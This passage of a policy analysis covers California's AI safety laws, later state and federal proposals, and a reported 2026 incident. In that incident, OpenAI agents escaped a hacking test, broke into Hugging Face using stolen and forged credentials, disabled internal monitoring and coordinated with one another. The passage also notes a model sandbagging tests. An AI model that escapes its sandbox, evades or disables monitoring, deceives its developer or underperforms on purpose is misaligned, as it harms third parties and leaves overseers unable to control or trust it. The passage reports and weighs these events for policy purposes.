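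The state's view of the complaints remains unclear. The attorney general's November lawsuit relies on older laws, so it is unlikely to decide whether a missing tier violates SB 53. If each release with missing assessments counted as one violation, the maximum fine for the three releases would be $3 million.

### Measuring disclosure before and after the law

A few cases can't show whether disclosure improved across the industry. In the 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues used, the average score on measures to reduce risk was 31 percent. That gives a starting point for comparison, but a higher score in 2026 would not prove that SB 53 had worked.

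Suppose the average for developers covered by the law rose from 31 to 45 percent, while the average for similar developers outside it rose from 31 to 41. Openness would then have risen by about 10 points across the industry for other reasons, and SB 53 could account for at most 4 of the 14 points. Even this comparison would be difficult to make, because the uncovered developers are mostly smaller or train less powerful models, and the covered ones faced European rules at the same time. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws similar to California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The Hugging Face intrusion would also have pushed every large developer to explain itself, even without a new law.

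Another weakness of these indexes is that they usually give credit for what a company publishes and can't easily check whether it is true or whether anyone acts on it. A researcher scoring OpenAI's framework would reasonably give it credit for having thresholds for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI had three releases and three sets of tiers, so a reader might have expected nine ratings by September, but by Forlini's account it had published none. Comparing each report with the framework behind it would reveal more than scoring either one alone, and would also account for promises that a company had quietly stopped keeping.

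The best evidence that the law has had an effect would be a change in something companies used to neglect, such as the safety reports that were late or missing in 2025. OpenAI published Astra's system card promptly, which is encouraging, but it had often published system cards on time before. The test is whether every developer now does so for every covered model, including the less prominent ones.

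### Useful evidence and duplicated paperwork

So far, disclosure has produced useful evidence mainly through system cards, which most large developers were already publishing. Astra's card disclosed a serious cyber danger and a decline in OpenAI's ability to monitor its own model. These disclosures seem to be more than empty paperwork, but it would be hard to show that OpenAI made them because of SB 53.

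The documents written for the law have been less informative. OpenAI had one framework for assessing its models and another for explaining its compliance, and its reports followed the one for assessing models. This is close to the "bureaucratic sludge" that the Reason Foundation predicted, although the fault is at least partly OpenAI's. The company chose the categories and tiers in its compliance framework and could have reported on them in a page or two. If it thought them useless, it could have changed them and published its reasons.

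The new frameworks gave outsiders commitments to enforce. Anthropic had argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments, and the Midas Project noticed the missing tiers within months. Whether public attention is enough depends on the attorney general and on how precise a framework must be for a developer to violate it. Ziosi and colleagues list the proper level of detail among the choices California still has to make. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, so this choice matters because a framework vague enough to fit any conduct produces hardly any evidence.

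In November, California's government recommended that the state set baseline standards instead of leaving them to AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The announcement cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests, and fears about AI that designs its own successors.

Nobody outside the government can yet judge the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, the most novel documents that SB 53 requires. Their value depends on whether the Office of Emergency Services has people who can understand them. It has hired at least one, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford. Two other contributors to the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI respectively.

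## July to November 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Safety advocates had worried about models acting outside their developers' control since before SB 1047. California's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents had been in effect for six months, but OpenAI still had no clear duty to report the attack.

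### From a test to another company's servers

The trouble started in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was training several research models to work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. It had cut many of them off from the internet and from one another. On May 12 an agent left a note for others in a system they shared, and by May 26 an agent had reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed such behavior late that month. In early July the agents overloaded the shared system until it stopped working, but the managers who handled the outage did not know what the team had seen or did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed testing, and by July 8 agents were online again.

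The test consisted of 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They broke in by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and using other people's login details, and they shared their discoveries with one another. Xinhua reports that, by the state's account, about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

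Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On July 16, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and gone to the police. It knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. OpenAI connected them with the Hugging Face attack the next day and told the public on July 21.

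Accounts of how OpenAI made the connection differ slightly. The state wrote in its later lawsuit that OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI credited its own alert in its August account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) suggests how these could both be true. After investigating, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details, learned that Hugging Face already had, and realized that its own models were responsible. Either way, Hugging Face had stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

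OpenAI concluded that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Before July, the company had monitored much of its other work but not this test.

### What the public learned, and when

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model as the attackers and said it had reduced their safeguards for the test. Many people in the industry wanted more detail. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University urging the company to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. Fortune (2026) reported that, a week after the first announcement, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post.

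| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | AI agents had attacked it; their owner was unknown |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its models were responsible |
| July 28 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | A detailed account of the attack; the agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| August 5 | OpenAI | A timeline of events inside the company, given at a security conference |
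| August 26 | OpenAI | A full technical report, including the warning signs that staff had missed since May |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups | Their own investigation of the models' behavior |
| Early October | OpenAI | Agents in use inside the company had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| November 16 | California's attorney general | OpenAI had admitted more than 80 losses of control during tests |

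OpenAI's early statements were prompt but incomplete. In July it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is consistent with the July 19 alert, but it did not mention that another team had seen agents online in May. The company may not have connected the two by then, and a legal duty to report would not have made it investigate any faster. But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses which questions to answer, and outsiders had to press OpenAI for the rest.

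Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days, according to Constantin. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) had added Google to the list of companies with such incidents. Advocacy groups alleged in a separate lawsuit that AI agents had gained access to an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). News organizations traced the database incident to OpenAI and the false report to Anthropic.

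### SB 53's four kinds of incident

The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. That conclusion is understandable given the law's list of critical safety incidents, although it is debatable whether one item on the list covers the attack.

A developer must report unauthorized access to a model's weights, including theft or alteration, only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI mentioned no theft of weights in its August account, and nobody was physically hurt.

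The agents probably did two of the things that SB 53 associates with catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and rebuilding some machines and replacing many login details must have cost Hugging Face far less than the law's $1 billion threshold.

The intrusion was a loss of control in the ordinary sense of the term. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" that showed loss-of-control incidents were possible with existing models. Under SB 53, however, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody.

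**Deceiving the developer.** This item requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside a test for deception and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but whether they used deception is less clear, because an agent can bypass a control without deceiving anyone. Some of the agents forged administrator credentials to get into OpenAI's systems, which looks more like deception.

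OpenAI could also have pointed out that the test was designed to make models hack, though the intended target was practice software, not OpenAI's own network, and the agents first got online during training, before the test in question. The remaining condition concerns catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents were "hyperfocused" on cheating and had no wider plan to do harm. But agents that can break into a well-defended company to cheat on a test could presumably break into a hospital for an equally trivial reason. OpenAI itself called the incident evidence that capable agents could take dangerous actions without human direction.

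A cautious developer might therefore have reported the attack as deception, and a court might have agreed that it should. The state evidently read the law more narrowly. According to Boone's account of the state's complaint, agents disabled OpenAI's monitoring, which seems to fit this item better than the Hugging Face attack does. Developers report incidents to the state in confidence, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report about the disabled monitoring.

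Even a clear duty to report the attack would have achieved little by itself. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so if OpenAI discovered this one on July 19, its report would have been due on August 3. OpenAI had disclosed the attack publicly by July 21. SB 1047's 72-hour limit would have moved the deadline to July 22, still after the disclosure.

An earlier trigger could have mattered much more. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that a model in training had reached the internet without permission. If California had required developers to report such an event within 15 days of noticing it, the report would have been due by the middle of June, almost four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The state might have done nothing with the report, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and why it mattered, and the managers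 who dealt with the outage in July might then have known about it. Instead, the warning failed to get from one part of OpenAI to another, much as a warning from United Airlines failed to reach TWA in 1974.

### Calls to widen the law

Senator Wiener told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack increased that risk.

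The veto explains only part of the gap, because Wiener also narrowed SB 53. His July 2025 draft covered losses of control that damaged property and set a lower bar for deception. Under that draft, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report, though lawyers might still have disputed whether copied data and compromised servers counted as property damage.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin reports that no other major AI laboratory had yet asked for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted it to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise that organization's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements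 throughout a model's development.

The definition would improve on SB 53 because it depends on what a model does instead of how many people it hurts. The attack on Hugging Face fits it easily, but the events of May fit less well. Although an agent that has escaped onto the internet might go on to attack someone, so far it has compromised only its developer's controls. OpenAI's emphasis on models in training is a little misleading. The attack fell outside SB 53 mainly because it injured nobody, and the same attack by a model already on sale would probably have fallen outside it too.

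Some observers suspected that OpenAI asked California for more regulation to put its rivals at a disadvantage. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, a chief executive, said a large company might already have the systems and money to comply when its competitors did not. OpenAI had described the new safeguards as a "great cost" that delayed its research. The request might also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer.

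How much the rules would favor OpenAI depends on how much of their cost is fixed. Suppose every developer has to spend $100 million on engineering secure test environments, and monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of computing. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing would pay an extra $2.1 billion, or 21 percent of its computing budget. One that spends $500 million would pay an extra $200 million, or 40 percent. The smaller developer's disadvantage comes from the engineering, since monitoring takes the same share of both budgets. Legislators could reduce that disadvantage by limiting the new duties to large frontier developers, as SB 53 does with most of its existing ones.

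OpenAI had another commercial reason to want the rules. By August it was already monitoring its most capable models during training and had put its largest planned training run on hold. A law would impose some of the same costs on Google, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had been in much the same position when it endorsed SB 53. A self-interested company can still propose a good rule, but legislators should check whether the rule's definition of a serious incident leaves out the company's own worst mistakes. The definition in OpenAI's proposal covers its most embarrassing incident but may not cover the warnings that preceded it.

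### Investigation and lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. In 2025 he approved its restructuring in return for a binding agreement on safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a digest of Politico reporting. The agreement required, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

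Other states were also pressing OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 that demanded transparency and accountability. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30.

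California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance law, which lets officials stop conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. Both are older than SB 53, which neither that page nor the complaint's introduction mentions. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's legal basis for suing, which is to enforce "consumer protection laws" and end a public nuisance. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" business practice, but the case as Bonta presents it doesn't depend on one.

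Bonta's case does rely on OpenAI's published safety statements. He argues that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments they could not escape. He alleges that the company instead deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. This part of the case resembles what SB 53 was meant to make possible, because it holds a company to its own statements. But Bonta could have brought it in 2024, before SB 53 became law, if OpenAI had made the same statements and the same attack had occurred.

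The other part of the case doesn't depend on what OpenAI published about safety. Bonta argues that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and left everyone else on the internet to bear the risk. Saying less, as critics feared SB 53 would encourage companies to do, would therefore offer less protection against this claim. The claim may also be harder to win. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but OpenAI says it had tested the environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. A court will have to decide whether OpenAI, which was measuring its models' ability to find unknown flaws, should have expected them to find some in its own defenses. The state will also have to show a threat to the public at large, although the harm known so far fell on a fairly small number of organizations.

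The fines under these older laws are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the fines at $2,500 per violation would total $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for every person OpenAI had misled, the total for 100,000 people would be $500 million.

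OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since July. He cited its technical report, the independent investigation, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Bonta, however, alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

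Both descriptions may be partly right. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of one attack, including agents' written reasoning that made the company look bad. It could still have held back information about dozens of other incidents, some of which may have been minor. The court has not yet tested any of these claims.

### Two readings of the same events

A market-oriented analyst can find much in this episode encouraging. Hugging Face caught the attackers and warned its users within days. OpenAI admitted its role without any law requiring it to, paused some of its training at considerable expense, and paid for outside help. When the attorney general thought the company had broken the law, he could use a law that already existed. Jon Hartley had predicted roughly this when he argued that existing law covers most of AI's harms. Even the count of more than 80 incidents came from an ordinary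 investigation rather than an SB 53 report.

The intrusion also gave supporters of open models an argument. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from a hacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and finished the work in hours, when it would usually have taken days. In 2024, critics of SB 1047 had warned that the bill would eliminate open models.

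Safety advocates can answer that OpenAI's candor about the Hugging Face intrusion is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works. By the time OpenAI spoke, the victim had gone public, called the police and hired forensic specialists. OpenAI could reasonably expect somebody to trace the attack to it, and being caught hiding it would have been far more embarrassing than disclosing it. OpenAI's handling of incidents that nobody else was investigating is a better test, and if the state's figures are right, it kept most of those to itself. Some of them may have been trivial, so a regulator would want to see them and judge.

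The timing also supports the advocates' case. The attorney general's inquiry produced a count of past incidents months after the attack, too late to protect Hugging Face, though it could still help punish OpenAI. An incident-reporting system is supposed to spread warnings before a serious accident. Anthropic and Meta turned out to have had breakouts too, so a short anonymous notice in June that agents in training were getting online might have led all three companies to check their defenses. SB 53 gave none of them a reason to send one. On this evidence, California's reporting system left out the kind of AI accident most likely to happen first.

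A defender of the high threshold could reply that it kept the state from receiving more reports than it could handle. The advocacy groups' complaint cites news reports that frontier developers were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. An office with only a few technical experts could not study all of those, and company engineers would have to spend time on each report. But legislators can choose a middle threshold. They could require a full report when a model enters another organization's systems without permission, and a quarterly tally of escapes that stay inside the developer's own network. Under those rules, the May breakouts would have gone into the tally at the end of June, and the attack on Hugging Face would have required its own report.

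## 2026: from disclosure to outside checks

SB 53 made companies describe their safety work in public. By the summer of 2026, people were arguing about who should check those descriptions, a question the agreement on disclosure had left open. In a June essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted qualified outsiders to test the models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three dangers.

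### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also enacted disclosure laws. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version that December. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026.

Like California's law, both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules and found that the most burdensome state proposals had failed, while those close to what companies already did had become law. None of the newer state bills revived the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

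New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a repeat offender risks a larger fine there than in California. The RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, but New York's general whistleblower law gives them some protection.

The early RAISE bill would also have required outside audits. CSIS reports that this provision met fierce opposition and that the signed law, like California's, only requires developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept its audit requirement, under which every developer of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor each year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs.

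The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also name the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read it, and the public gets a high-level summary. The Assembly committee notes that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. A year earlier, California had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 to satisfy the industry's trade groups.

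This kind of audit could settle disputes that outsiders can't, such as the Midas Project's complaint about the missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra. An Illinois auditor could ask for OpenAI's internal records.

The auditor would have more trouble judging a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards, since almost any safeguard might comply. California's abandoned 2025 draft would have required a warning about passages too vague to judge, but the committee's list of what an Illinois report must contain doesn't include one. Illinois therefore strengthens the check on whether companies keep their promises, but still lets them promise little.

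### What California's SB 813 does

California instead began by deciding who is qualified to examine AI systems, before requiring anyone to be examined. The state Senate gave SB 813 final legislative approval on August 30, 2026, by a vote of 37 to 0, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading because SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to have an audit.

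The law creates a category of AI auditor called the independent verification organization. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which companies, universities and nonprofits have enough expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and in choosing how to measure them, to qualify. By January 1, 2028, it must set the application requirements, publish its criteria and decide how to suspend auditors for misconduct such as hiding a conflict of interest. Safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will sit on the working groups that advise the agency.

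The company under examination may pay the verifier at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. SB 813 gives the verifier no right of access, so it sees only what the company agrees to show. A designated verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to report what it found about any particular model. A developer could therefore hire a verifier, show it part of the evidence and keep an unfavorable result to itself, unless another law or its own contract required publication.

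The table compares SB 813 with the Illinois law and two proposals from June 2026. Anthropic published one. The other, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Anthropic's proposal | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must large developers hire an examiner? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, regularly | Yes, twice a year |
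| What the examiner may see | Whatever it reasonably needs | Whatever the company agrees to | The company's best models and unredacted reports, with answers to relevant questions | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
| What it judges | Compliance and internal controls | Depends on the contract | Whether the company's account of its risks is right | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate |
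| What the public learns | A summary from the company | The verifier's general methods, if the legislature shares them | The examiner's own review | Combined findings from a federal center |

The public would learn the most from Anthropic's version. The evaluator would publish its own review, comment on whether the company had redacted too much, and explain any disagreement with the company's estimate of the danger. These duties go well beyond checking a company's conduct against its framework.

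### A shield that shrank

The main incentive for hiring a verifier in California is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, it is relevant but not conclusive evidence that the system underwent an audit under a standard identified by the state. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, warned that this could make audits compulsory in practice, because companies would buy them for protection in court. It wanted the law to say that skipping an audit could not by itself prove negligence. A company that buys an audit as a defense will look for one it expects to pass, although supporters of outside checks might count the pressure to get audited in the bill's favor.

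SB 813 originally offered a much bigger incentive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the first version, under which private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. Plaintiffs could have recovered damages for injuries caused by a certified system only by proving intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

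Anyone who values liability as an alternative to regulation had good reason to oppose this trade. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety practices. The first version would have replaced the courts' judgment with a certificate from a firm the developer had probably paid. At the committee's request, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, reduced the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut, but the enacted law includes neither provision.

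By July 2026, amendments to the bill had added a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care, banking and cybersecurity. McNerney removed the commission and its standards on August 24. The final law has the state choose competent examiners but doesn't specify what level of safety they should require.

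### Private verifiers as a market

Before these laws, California's legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to require AI audits. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have professional standards, certification and a duty of confidentiality before audits were required. The committee concluded that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle.

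Few people will start an auditing firm while no law requires developers to hire one, and legislators hesitate to require audits while so few firms exist. Illinois created demand for auditors by requiring audits before the profession had developed. California is trying to organize the profession first, but auditors will still need customers.

Many people who distrust regulators find private verifiers attractive, as Ball did in 2024. A private firm can match industry salaries, specialize in one danger and replace an outdated test without waiting for a new rule. Some academics go further and propose a regulatory market, in which the government specifies the results it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must hire one of them. The regulators compete to achieve those results cheaply.

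Even then, some decisions belong to the government. *Regulatory Markets*, a paper on AI governance, observes that most of the choices involved are about values, such as how much risk to public health or political stability a society will accept in return for innovation. Citizens make these choices through law and politics. A biologist can estimate how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, but has no special authority to decide how much help is tolerable. SB 813 doesn't set such a limit or require anyone to buy verification, so it creates only part of a regulatory market.

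Another market-oriented proposal would make AI companies reveal how safe they are by letting them choose which rules they follow. According to the summary in *WSJ Opinion*, the economist Roland Fryer suggested that a company could either open itself to a certified auditor in exchange for lighter regulation or keep its secrets and pay for all the harm it causes.

Suppose a developer must choose between an audit and liability for the harm its models cause. The audit costs $2 million, and a developer that fails it pays a $200 million penalty. A safe developer expects its models to cause $10 million of harm a year, so it will choose the audit. A risky developer expects $100 million of harm. If the auditor has an 80 percent chance of catching it, an audit would cost it $162 million on average, so it will choose liability. Others can infer from this choice that the developer is risky, without inspecting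 it.

If the auditor has only a 40 percent chance of catching it, the audit costs the risky developer $82 million on average, and it will choose the audit too. In this example, the scheme works only if auditors catch at least 49 percent of dangerous companies. That is hard when a model like Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without its developer noticing. The liability option also has a familiar weakness, since a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe.

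### Who pays the examiner

The California Senate Judiciary Committee worried in 2025 that verifiers competing for business would lower their standards to attract clients. SB 813 now forbids fees that depend on the result, which prevents the most blatant form of this problem but doesn't stop a client from switching to a more lenient verifier the next year.

Suppose a verifier earns $4 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report gives it a 50 percent chance of losing the contract, the report costs it $10 million on average. If a soft report carries a 5 percent chance that someone will expose it later and destroy the rest of the verifier's business, worth $60 million, that report costs it $3 million on average. The verifier therefore has a financial reason to write the soft report, even though nobody has offered a bribe and the fee is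 the same either way.

A state could reduce the pressure by assigning verifiers to companies, or by paying them from a common fund that every large developer pays into. Anthropic's June proposal suggested pooled or government funding. SB 813 includes neither, though verifiers must disclose changes in their funding and can lose their designation over a conflict of interest. The risk to a verifier's reputation may still help, especially if someone publishes its conclusions so that outsiders can compare them with later accidents.

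Stricter entry rules may make verifiers more trustworthy but leave fewer of them. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the original SB 813, told the Senate committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify. Fathom may have sincerely believed in a scheme that would bring it work, but legislators had reason to be careful about letting it help write the qualifications.

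Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it sets up a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from performing covered audits after that date. A covered audit examines the internal controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This definition probably excludes a watchdog that compares public documents on its own initiative, as the Midas Project does. It might include a small nonprofit that a developer invites to inspect its controls, and having to register could discourage such a group.

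The Business Software Alliance raised nearly opposite objections to SB 813. It said that California was acting too early and might favor particular methods before anyone knew which worked, but also that the bill required no minimum experience, accreditation or record of similar work. Both worries are reasonable, but a new field has few firms with long records, so the requirements the group wanted would keep out many newcomers. The group preferred international standards and companies' own impact assessments. OpenAI, a member of the group, supported both bills, which suggests that software companies did not all share the group's view.

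AI companies may hire outside auditors before California has decided what makes a good one. In early December, the White House and a group of AI companies set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for the companies to hire external safety auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and says they also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards. The accord behind these deadlines is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It should at least create some demand for auditors, but the companies could still limit what their auditors see, and nobody could fine them for missing the deadline.

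### Two assessments of disclosure

Two think tanks with different outlooks published reviews of the state laws that autumn. In October, the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favors free markets, released John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments.

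Bailey's judgment matters because he made it after the Hugging Face intrusion, when a supporter of disclosure could easily have decided it was too weak. The Reason Foundation had praised SB 53 on similar grounds before the law was tested. Bailey's argument is stronger against rules that prescribe a particular safeguard, which may soon be obsolete, than against independent audits, because auditors can change their methods as the technology changes.

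In November, Ziosi and colleagues called SB 53 a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The Carnegie Endowment report says California will need a stronger system for evaluating models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates its own research. The authors still defend the law's basic method of "trust but verify".

California has so far done much more to require disclosure than to verify it. SB 53 lets the attorney general investigate a suspected lie but doesn't assign anyone to look for lies, and SB 813 makes outside verification available without requiring it. Because companies can choose whether they are examined and by whom, the state still relies heavily on what they report.

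Both reports treat disclosure as a first step, and supporters of lighter and heavier regulation can agree on that as long as the next step is left unspecified. A market-oriented analyst may expect published evidence to show which rules are unnecessary, while many safety advocates think the evidence is already available. On September 16, ARI (2026) and other groups, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted the government, rather than companies, to set those standards, and they wanted mandatory, independent audits.

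### Three bills in Congress

In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that one of the eleven bills would require disclosure, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor.

In early December, lawmakers had three more ambitious proposals to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in who would examine the models and how much the government would decide in advance.

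| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Representative Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | No general approval, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
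| Furthest step beyond disclosure | The power to block a release | Licensing | Limits on how fast a developer's models improve |

The FRONTIER Act would stay closest to the original agreement, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act is a licensing law, the kind of rule that market-oriented supporters of SB 53 praised California for avoiding. Under the SAFE AI Act, federal officials could also require companies to keep a specified degree of human oversight over their research, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which would presumably include the attack on Hugging Face.

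The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft but the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. Obernolte helped lead the original FRONTIER Act but had not signed on to the revised one. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous release almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, and anyone who expects rapid progress in AI would agree. The delay would also give the government time to hire evaluators with the expertise that critics of regulation say it lacks.

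Market-oriented analysts could fairly see these bills as confirming an old fear that a modest disclosure law might grow into much heavier regulation. OpenAI gave that warning in 2025, and licensing bills reached Congress little more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53. But the timing doesn't show that disclosure caused the demand for licensing, because OpenAI's models had attacked another company in the meantime. Without any disclosure law, the attack would probably have produced a similar demand, and legislators would have had less evidence for deciding how to respond.

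AI companies have not moved consistently in one direction either, and a company's general support for regulation is evidently a poor guide to the bill it will write. After Amodei called for binding rules in June, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law, and thought business interests had won. Meanwhile, according to Xinhua, OpenAI was asking Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

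### Whether the state laws survive

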